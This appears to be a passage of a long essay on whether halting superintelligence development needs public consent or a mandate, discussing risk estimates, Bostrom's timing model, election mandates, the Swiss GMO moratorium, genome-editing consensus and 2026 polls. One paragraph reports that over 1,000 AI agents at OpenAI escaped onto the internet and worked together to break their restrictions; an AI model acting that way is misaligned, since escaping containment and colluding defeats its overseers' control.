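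Many ordinary activities besides flying put other people at risk. Smith points out that making toast carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The blogger Nicholas Decker adds driving to work and talking to people, who might catch the flu. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he concludes that the risk of killing other people does not by itself settle whether AI development is acceptable. He is right, but comparing superintelligence to toast leaves out a very large difference in risk.

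One way to account for the difference is to require consent only for risks above a threshold, such as the one in 500,000 that Smith considers. But a determined person can get under any threshold. Suppose someone picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at a stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below that threshold, but the act is still outrageous. A threshold also gives people a reason to spread danger around. In an example of McCarthy's, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, which puts one neighbour at a one in 100,000 risk, or in a river, which puts a million people at a one in a million risk each. A threshold between those two figures forbids only the pond, even though the river has about a 63% chance of killing someone if the risks downstream are independent.

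McCarthy uses his sliding scale instead of a threshold. Smith objects that this weakens rights, because someone's wish for toast would then override a neighbour's right against the risk of a toaster fire. Smith proposes measuring risk by normalcy as well as by probability. For AI, that would mean asking whether a catastrophe would take a bizarre run of events, as a fatal toaster fire would, or would be an unsurprising result of building something nobody could control.

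A public procedure is the more practical replacement for individual consent, and societies already use one for flying. Legislatures authorize safety rules for all airlines, and people under the flight path can vote for legislators who would change the rules, but nobody has a personal veto. For superintelligence, Häggström accepts that asking everyone for consent would amount to a blanket ban, and in *Full speed ahead!* asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

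His proposal fits the all-affected principle, which the political theorists Fung and Gray state as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They give the example of an American whose effect on the climate harms the interests of foreigners, who have no democratic way to influence him. People outside the United States are in much the same position toward an AI company in San Francisco. The principle gives them a claim to some influence, and gives the same claim to people who would lose from a halt, but it does not specify how much influence or through which institution.

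No world electorate exists, so the available procedures are national laws, agreements between governments and organized public deliberation. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation, with AI models helping to draft a document that most of the world could accept. This might be a useful way to find out what people think, but it is a flawed way to get their permission, because the companies would be organizing the procedure that decides whether they may continue.

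### What a free society allows by default

Defenders of the companies can reply that in a liberal society people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody voted on whether to allow the first search engine, and no vote should have been required. If every new activity needed approval from everyone it might affect, majorities could stop unpopular people from publishing, trading or inventing anything. Defenders can also argue that legitimacy is a standard for those who make and enforce decisions for others. Companies do not govern, so lacking a mandate may not make them illegitimate.

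This reply does show that step 4 is badly worded. A reckless AI company, like a reckless driver, lacks permission to endanger people, not a mandate to rule them. But the freedom to act without asking has always been weaker when the act endangers others. A company needs approval before it can sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, and ordinary legislation was enough to create those requirements. The liberal default determines who may act when no law covers the matter, but it doesn't imply that legislators need an extraordinary mandate to change the law.

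Some companies have accepted limits on their freedom to continue, but they left it to themselves to judge when those limits had been reached. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes 2025 statements in which Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

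### The dispute over the size of the risk

The reversal argument depends on step 1, and many people do not believe that the risk is large. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating it. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. A quarter of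 the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. Under one common scoring rule, reliably telling her from a perfect forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. So a group of forecasters could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone being able to prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on these numbers, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

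Their criticism seriously weakens any defence of a moratorium that cites a 10% risk as if someone had measured it, but it does less to weaken the demand for consent. Even 0.38% is about 1,900 times Smith's illustrative threshold of one in 500,000. Anyone who accepts a threshold near that level would have to judge the risk very close to zero to let the companies proceed without permission. And if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is that low. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology similarly argues that uncertainty can support either side, so it does not by itself favour leaving AI unrestricted.

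Reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their principle applies only to the state, because companies do not coerce anyone. That answer would fail if exposing people to a danger they cannot escape is similar enough to coercing them that it needs the same kind of justification.

### The harm done by delay

A halt would also put lives at risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. A superintelligence might find cures. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

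His simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

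that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would choose. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He sets aside future generations in the paper, though many people care whether there will be any. His surgery comparison fits the demand for consent, since surgeons ask before they operate even when the odds are good. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

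But the decision to build superintelligence affects everyone on Earth, and people disagree about it. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. A dying woman of 80 could reasonably object to a ban that the healthy majority imposed for its own safety. The ban would do more than fail to save her, because a government enforcing it would stop other people from trying to. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, warns that researchers in the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and urges them to open their judgements to democratic scrutiny. Its argument therefore supports asking the public about the responses as well as the danger.

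### Who has to prove what

Someone who accepts all this may still think that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use force. Mattila takes this position in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI researcher David Krueger. Mattila regards AI systems as code and information, and thinks state control of them would threaten free speech and private enterprise. He supports strict controls on nuclear weapons because anyone can see what they do, but thinks that people who want similar controls on software must first explain convincingly how it would kill everyone. Krueger, who thinks extinction is more likely than not on the present course, admits that the details are hard to predict, but asks why anyone would gamble with humanity's future.

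Each is right about a different kind of decision. A court that sends someone to prison requires proof of guilt, and a moratorium backed by prison terms should at least state clearly what it forbids and why. For new medicines, however, the manufacturer must show that the product is safe, partly because it has the product and can run the tests. AI companies are in a similar position, since they have the models, the test results and the staff, and outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to publish. It would be odd to let a company continue because its critics had failed to produce evidence that only the company could collect.

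The proof needed should also depend on how much force the government would use and for how long. While a case is pending, courts in many countries can order someone to stop a disputed activity on weaker evidence than a final judgment would require, especially if the damage could not be repaired later.

### If both sides need authorization

Suppose, then, that companies need public permission to build a superintelligence and governments need public authority to ban it for good. Neither has such a mandate. Waiting for the public to decide favors the companies, because development continues in the meantime.

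A temporary halt has the better claim to democratic legitimacy because people can still choose later whether to build superintelligence or ban it permanently. Companies can resume if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if they build a superintelligence and the danger is real, there may be nobody left to change course. A permanent ban could in principle be repealed, so it is less final than a disaster, but people would have to give up the benefits before they have had a chance to decide whether they want them.

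At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's halt would lead to roughly 62 million avoidable deaths at most, and even that assumes a superintelligence would have ended all deaths at once. In a world of 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, so the halt would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. That seems achievable for someone who starts from a risk of 10%, if governments used the year to test systems and improve safety methods, but it is impossible for someone who starts from 0.38%, because the entire risk is smaller than the required cut.

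Bostrom's more detailed models also often favour a pause, usually of months or a few years, but he would generally place it after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system under controlled conditions, and he expects safety work to go fastest at that stage. This plan depends on the controls working. According to Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break their restrictions. The company had taken nearly two weeks to discover this. Those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence. If developers cannot reliably contain today's systems, it is safer to pause before they train much stronger ones, even if that slows safety research.

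A halt keeps this advantage only if it is temporary. The statement against superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". That puts the burden of authorization on the builders, as the reversal argument requires. But scientists might never reach a consensus, and the prohibition would then be permanent without anyone having chosen that. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban with a pause that has no fixed end date. The pause has a stronger claim than the ban, and its claim would be stronger still if it lapsed on a set date unless Congress voted to renew it. Each renewal should then require better evidence than the last, because the people waiting for a cure will have waited longer.

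## What counts as a public mandate

If a permanent halt and a superintelligence both need the public's permission, people must be able to tell when the public has given it. Under premise 2, a halt requires an explicit public mandate. The mandate must come from the public itself, not a committee of experts, through a recognized procedure that people agreed beforehand would settle the question. It must also cover a clearly described measure. A vote for "responsible AI" would not authorize a training cap of 10²⁴ operations, since companies that train models with far more computation also call themselves responsible.

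### What a mandate is not

The favourable polls that campaigners often point to record only opinions. Someone who tells a pollster that she supports a moratorium knows that nothing will happen as a result, so she has little reason to work out what she would have to give up under one.

Salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote, differs from both support and authorization. Seventy per cent of voters may support a measure that none of them considers when voting. Politicians can safely ignore support of that kind, which is why campaigners try to raise salience. Yet people can authorize a measure without caring much about it. Swiss voters decide several national questions a year, including some dull ones, and all the results are binding.

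A public mandate comes from a majority and binds even the people who voted against it, whereas consent has to come from each individual. A surgeon, for example, needs the patient's consent, and a vote by the patient's neighbours cannot replace it. A mandate is therefore weaker than consent, but it is a workable substitute when asking everyone is impossible.

Most people have acquiesced in the development of AI so far, meaning they have not objected. This may show that they approve, or only that they never had a convenient moment to object. Silence is better evidence of approval when people had an easy, well-known way to object and didn't use it.

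Journalists use the word "mandate" more loosely. *Does Obama Have a “Mandate”?* (2008), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, counted 204 news stories since election day that contained "Obama", "election" and "mandate". In popular usage, according to the post, a mandate means that voters endorsed the winner's proposals. Politicians respond to such talk, and political scientists have found that members of Congress behave differently after an election they see as a mandate. This response could help a moratorium pass, but it isn't evidence that anyone voted for one.

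### Five ways of asking the public

| Instrument | What it authorizes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| General election | Particular people to govern until the next election | Voters choose between bundles of policies, so the result may hide what they think of any one |
| Legislative vote | A law with an exact text | Legislators may pass something that voters never considered or that most of them oppose |
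| Referendum | The measure on the ballot paper | The question may be vague or misleading, few people may vote, or the result may be only advisory |
| Citizens' assembly | Nothing by itself, since it makes recommendations | The government may ignore it, and the organizers may tilt it through their choice of question and speakers |
| Opinion poll | Nothing | Answers depend on the wording, and many people have no settled view |

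Legislators can vote on a measure that is precise down to the number of computing operations, but the public takes part only through people it elected earlier, often for other reasons. The vote carries a public mandate if the winning legislators had promised the measure and voters had a real chance to reject it. Otherwise the legislature is using its ordinary authority, which may well be enough.

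A referendum is the most direct way to get a public mandate, if the question is clear. In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. The ballot paper did not mention the single market or the customs union, and Parliament spent more than three years arguing about what the voters had authorized. A referendum on "pausing AI" that left the threshold and the length of the pause to ministers would lead to the same argument. The United States has no national referendum, and when several states voted on a nuclear weapons freeze in 1982, they could only advise the federal government.

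Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended removing the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution. The government then held a referendum, in which 66.4% of voters agreed. The assembly gave politicians the confidence to hold the vote, but the mandate came from the referendum. France held no referendum on the proposals of its 150-member climate assembly, and President Macron rejected some and weakened others after promising to pass them on "without filter".

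A few such bodies have discussed AI. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to advise on European AI policy. In Britain, a panel of 11 people followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and made recommendations, which, like the Belgian group's advice, were not binding.

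Even a much larger assembly could not authorize a moratorium by itself, because the rest of the public would still not have agreed to one. Its members start out as a fair sample of the public, but after several weekends of evidence they know far more than the people they were meant to resemble. Their conclusions suggest what the public might think if it studied the matter, which is useful to know about a subject as technical as AI.

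### Dahl's criticism of the presidential mandate

Most claims to a mandate rest on winning an election. On election night in 1980, Vice-President-elect George H. W. Bush called Ronald Reagan's victory, with 50.9% of the vote, a mandate for peace, prosperity, opportunity and hope, among other things. The political scientist Robert Dahl opened a famous attack on such claims with Bush's statement, first in a lecture and then in a 1990 article, "Myth of the Presidential Mandate".

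In the lecture, Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, traces the idea to Andrew Jackson, the first president to claim that his election expressed the people's support for his policy. Woodrow Wilson later gave the theory its standard form, in which the president alone speaks for the whole nation. Dahl reduces the theory to four steps:

1. An election gives the winner the legal authority of the office.
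2. It shows that more voters wanted the winner than wanted anyone else.
3. It also shows that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and want those policies carried out.
4. When the president and Congress disagree about policy, the president should therefore prevail.

Dahl accepts the first two steps, so the argument depends on the third, and he thinks the evidence for it is poor. He relies on Stanley Kelley, who used surveys to study why people voted as they did in the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Large majorities of the people who cared about the issues supported some of the winners' main policies on them. But no more than 21% of respondents mentioned any one of those policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties. In 1980, many of Ronald Reagan's voters were mainly voting against Jimmy Carter.

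Before 1940 there were no systematic surveys of this kind, so no president could have backed up the third step when he claimed his mandate. Since then, researchers have usually published their analysis years after the winner told the country what the election meant. Kelley thought surveys at least made a well-founded claim possible. Dahl agrees that it may be possible in principle, but expects careful analysis to give most presidents little support.

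Jackson's own case comes closest to what supporters of a moratorium would need. He vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States in 1832, the bank became the main issue in that year's election, and he won. Even some of his opponents privately regarded the result as something like a popular ratification. A party that wanted a mandate for a moratorium could try to do the same by committing to one plainly and making the election about AI. Including a moratorium in a long platform would not be enough. By the same reasoning, the Democrats' victory in November 2026 is not a mandate for Sanders and Casar's bill unless there is good evidence that people voted Democratic because of the bill.

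Kelley's full statement of the mandate theory includes a rule that closely resembles premise 2. Under this rule, governments should not make major innovations, except in emergencies, unless voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. People who call for a mandate on AI are therefore applying an old idea, and supporters of a moratorium could claim its emergency exception.

Dahl's criticism also creates a problem for premise 2. He still thinks that winning an election gives presidents and members of Congress the authority to try to get their policies adopted by constitutional means, and that each may argue that a majority agrees. If he is right, elections almost never produce explicit mandates, and Americans have no national referendum to produce them instead. A rule that drastic laws need an explicit mandate would then make nearly every drastic law that Congress has passed illegitimate,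 including the draft, and it is more plausible that the rule is too strict.

### How a winning party can be on the losing side of every issue

Dahl's doubts are about what voters had in mind, but a separate problem would remain even if a perfect survey revealed everyone's views. It is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties, and the economist J. S. Kelly sets out a five-voter version in *The Ostrogorski paradox* (1989).

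Suppose parties X and Y disagree about an AI moratorium, taxes and health care. Five voters each choose the party they agree with on more issues. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue.

| Voter | AI moratorium | Taxes | Health care | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | Y | X |
| B | X | Y | X | X |
| C | Y | X | X | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
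| Result | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

X wins the election 3 to 2, although Y has the more popular position on every issue. If X had promised a moratorium, its leader would claim a mandate for a policy that three of the five voters oppose. If X had instead promised to leave AI alone, its victory would look like a rejection of a moratorium, even though three of the five wanted one.

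The example assumes that voters weigh each issue equally. If C cared more about the moratorium than about taxes and health care combined, C would switch to Y, and Y would win. An election is therefore better evidence of voters' views on an issue when that issue matters more to them, which is another reason to take Jackson's bank seriously as a precedent.

With three issues and a large electorate, *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the probability of the full paradox below 2%, however closely voters follow party lines. But a campaigner who claims a mandate for a moratorium is mistaken if the winner holds the minority position on AI alone, which is far more likely. Suppose that each voter's view on each of the three issues is an independent coin toss. A voter then agrees with their chosen party about the moratorium three times in four, so the correlation between voters' views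 on the moratorium and their votes is ¾ − ¼ = ½. In a large electorate, the chance that the winning party is in the minority on the moratorium is arccos(½)/π, or one in three. Real voters tend to share their party's views, which lowers the figure, while a campaign about more than three issues would raise it.

Voting on each issue separately would show what the majority wants on the moratorium, which is the best argument for a referendum. But in the example, Y's position would win all three referendums, and A, B and C, a majority of the voters, would each lose two of them. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Voting for a party lets people trade an issue they care less about for one they care about more. A separate vote makes sense for a question too grave to settle as part of a package, and both supporters and opponents of a moratorium describe AI that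 way.

### The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops

Switzerland has put a moratorium on a technology to a national vote. Citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can propose a constitutional amendment, which passes if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. Environmental, consumer and farming groups used this procedure to propose a five-year ban on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Swiss agriculture. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and all 26 cantons approved the ban, on a turnout of 42%, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping*. It was only the fifteenth popular initiative to pass in modern Swiss history.

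According to CORDIS's *Switzerland votes in favour of five-year GM ban*, the Swiss government and parliament had both recommended voting against the ban. Business groups also opposed it, but the economics minister accepted the result and confirmed that the moratorium would start the next day. This was a full public mandate because the voters knew what they were approving and for how long, and everyone had accepted the procedure before anyone knew the result.

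About 23% of eligible voters voted yes (0.557 × 0.42). Those who stayed at home could have voted and knew that the result would bind them, so their abstention can fairly be treated as acquiescence, even though a critic could say that a minority imposed the ban on everyone else.

The vote also shows how a mandate differs from a poll. A month earlier, a survey reported in GMWatch's *Swiss likely to approve GM moratorium* (2005) had found 47% in favour, 36% against and 17% undecided. Excluding the undecided, 57% were in favour, very close to the result. But if the government had banned the crops because of the poll, opponents could have complained that they never had the chance to campaign and vote.

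Parliament has since extended the moratorium several times. The government proposed the first extension, to November 2013, to give a national research programme on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants time to finish, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. The programme's final report was due in 2012, but the moratorium continued. The lower house voted 144 to 27 for another four years in 2021 and 153 to 42 for five more in 2025, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability* and blue News' *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Nobody in the upper house voted against the latest extension, Swissinfo reports. The moratorium now runs to the end of 2030.

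By then it will have lasted 25 years, of which voters approved five. Parliament approved the other 20 under its ordinary authority. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, but nobody has done so over an extension. The arrangement resembles a compute cap that lapses unless the legislature renews it. It shows that such a cap can last a long time, and also how easily a temporary ban can become routine.

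New technology has also dated the mandate. CRISPR, which can edit a plant's genes without adding any from another species, was developed after the 2005 vote. In 2021 the lower house refused to exempt gene-edited plants from the ban, but it is hard to say that voters had decided the matter in 2005. According to Buhl's April 2026 explainer for a Swiss broadcaster, *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*, the government wants a new law that would allow CRISPR plants under certain conditions, but it had not yet reached parliament. A ban on "superintelligence" or "frontier AI" would face the same problem sooner, because AI changes faster than crops do.

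In February 2026, opponents of genetic engineering sought a new mandate for strict rules by submitting an initiative with more than 133,000 signatures by their own count (Marjanović 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). The federal authorities found only 96,200 of them valid, and the initiative failed. SRF's *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative* reports that the organizers believe at least 5,000 more valid signatures went missing and have filed a criminal complaint. The authorities reply that they can count only what they receive. Whoever is right, the failure doesn't show what voters think of the proposal, because a recognized procedure can fail before the public votes.

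The Swiss vote has a serious weakness as a model for AI because it asked people to give up very little. The government said during the campaign that the ban would have hardly any practical effect, because existing law already required at least five years of testing and approval before anyone could plant a genetically modified crop, according to SpaceDaily's *Swiss Approve Five-Year Ban On GM In Farming*. The moratorium also exempts field trials and imported food and animal feed, according to the federal biosafety committee (SECB) in *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The vote shows that the public can authorize a technology ban against its government's advice, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people would vote for a halt that took away tools they use every day or products they were looking forward to.

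### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child's descendants inherit the change. Scientists asked for the public's approval of it but named no procedure for giving that approval.

In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organizing committee's closing statement, said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue, and the committee wanted the position "revisited on a regular basis" as knowledge and attitudes changed.

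Readers immediately disagreed about what the committee had done. An account carried in Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) called the statement a moratorium in effect. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported that there was no ban or moratorium. Both had a point, because the committee could not forbid anything, but a scientist who followed its advice would have had to stop. *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such editing, called the outcome inconclusive.

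The meaning of "consensus" was more uncertain. It could mean agreement within one country or across the world. The committee recognized each nation's right to regulate, but added that all nations share the human genome. It recommended an international forum that would include patients, religious leaders and members of the public. The forum would inform governments, but nobody was responsible for declaring that a consensus existed. Consensus also requires more agreement than a majority does. A 60% vote in favour would be a clear mandate, but few people would call it a consensus with 40% opposed.

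In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later imprisoned him for illegal medical practice. A second summit met in Hong Kong the week of He's announcement. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position and still called clinical use irresponsible, but said it was time to plan a path toward trials. Its list of conditions now included attention to "societal effects", where the first committee had required consensus. In 2019 Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis, who had both served on the first committee, joined 16 others in calling for an explicit, fixed-term moratorium. Under their proposal, each country could then decide for itself, once it had established that its society broadly agreed.

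The condition sounded like a promise to the public, but experts wrote it, and within three years other experts had weakened it considerably without a public vote. The Swiss moratorium lasted longer partly because anyone who wanted to end it had to persuade a parliament that voters could overrule.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", and repeats much of the 2015 wording. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon.

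Like the genome statement, this one left people arguing about whether it was a ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is strange for a text that opens by calling for a prohibition, though it fits the first condition.

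The second condition is a public mandate to resume development, and the signatories do not say that governments need a mandate to stop it. Someone could therefore consistently sign the statement and believe that Congress may impose the prohibition tomorrow by an ordinary vote, with the public deciding only whether to lift it. Campaigners who cite the statement in support of premise 2 have misread it. If anything, it fits the opposing view that governments may act first and let the public decide later.

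The AI policy analyst Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected to this structure in an exchange recorded by the blogger Zvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried by the phrase "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also thought that any real policy for enforcing it would be much less pleasant to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, since he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Others defended the vagueness. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

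Tegmark's comparison works for the call to prohibit, because legislators can supply definitions later, but less well for the condition that ends the prohibition. If nobody knows what counts as buy-in, companies can claim to have it, opponents can deny it, and neither can prove the other wrong. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

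An opinion poll should not be enough for a public mandate. The institute published one with the statement, in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission and that "we did". But the institute had asked a sample of Americans, who had no power to give or refuse permission. If their answers counted as a mandate, a later poll with the opposite result would too, and companies with large advertising budgets would have a strong reason to produce one. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) or the public would not let them build it.

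A stricter reading would follow the Irish example. Scientists would first have to report that they agreed on safety, since voters cannot sensibly approve a risk that nobody has assessed. A citizens' assembly could then question the scientists and publish its reasons. A binding decision would follow, on a specific proposal that named the kind of system, the controls on it and who could build it. Countries with national referendums could hold one. The United States would need an act of Congress, preferably after an election in which candidates had taken clear positions.

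"Strong" suggests more than a bare majority. A supermajority rule today would protect the companies that are already building, but once a prohibition was in force, it would protect the prohibition. That is easier to justify because a decision to build may be irreversible. That possibility would also justify waiting a year or two for a second vote, to check that the first did not reflect a passing mood.

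No procedure of this kind settles whose buy-in is necessary. If a large majority of Americans approved a superintelligence, they would also be accepting the risk for people in Kenya and Brazil who had no vote. The signatories wrote "public" in the singular, but there are nearly 200 national publics, and some cannot vote freely. Giving each a veto would again let a single holdout block everyone else. A treaty might require approval from a large share of its member countries, representing most of their combined population. That would fall well short of asking all of humanity, but it would come much closer than a poll in one country.

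## Public opinion and votes on AI in 2026

Nobody would need to mobilize the public if it had already authorized a halt to AI development. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, and on 3 November voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but support for a full stop is much weaker when pollsters also offer a milder option. The November measures dealt with buildings, water and electricity, not with which AI models companies may train.

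### Slowing down and stopping

Quinnipiac University's poll offered the widest choice, asking which of four answers came closest to respondents' view of what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would speed up. The pollsters reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported, earlier that month, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

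Many pollsters ask only about the speed of AI development. In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Other pollsters' figures for "too fast" varied widely. Public First found 44% in April (reported in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026)), Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in March, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Hardly anyone in these surveys thinks AI is moving too slowly. But these answers don't show which policies people want, and someone who thinks AI is developing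 too fast might be content with safety tests.

Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in an August 2023 survey of 1,001 Americans, 72% already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, Congress had still not passed a law to slow AI down.

Safety rules are more popular than a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026), 80% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations, including 79% of Republicans. Sanders and Casar's bill would create such a body, so that part of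 the bill may be closer to what the public wants than the part that imposes a halt.

In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it. The Future of Life Institute published a figure of 64% in 2025, also from Bryson Gillette (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025), but the firm had asked 2,000 adults a different question, so the two figures don't show that opposition has fallen.

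Opposition to superintelligence does not extend to AI in general. In a June survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% thought its benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. British opinion on regulation looks similar to American opinion. Among Britons, 89% want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. This support is strong, but such a regulator might never order a halt.

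### Why two polls on a pause differ by 20 points

Campaigners can cite a much more favorable figure than Quinnipiac's 30%. In an early September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported the Sanders and Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reports support of 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. A week later, Public First asked 2,064 adults online for Politico whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or let it continue. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

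Much of the 20-point gap comes from undecided respondents. Only about 7% of the Data for Progress sample took neither side. Among people who took a side, support was 68/(68 + 25), or about 73%, in the first poll and 48/(48 + 31), or about 61%, in the second, which reduces the gap to 12 points. Chance differences between random samples of this size would rarely exceed three or four points.

The difference between likely voters and all adults explains very little of what is left. Public First also broke down its results by 2024 presidential vote. Republican voters supported a pause by 44% to 40%, with 16% unsure, and Democratic voters supported one by 58% to 28%, with 13% unsure. If the two groups are about equal in size, 51% of them combined supported a pause and 34% opposed it. Supporters were therefore 60% of those who took a side, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Leaving out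 people who voted for neither party reduces the number of "don't knows" but hardly changes the balance of opinion.

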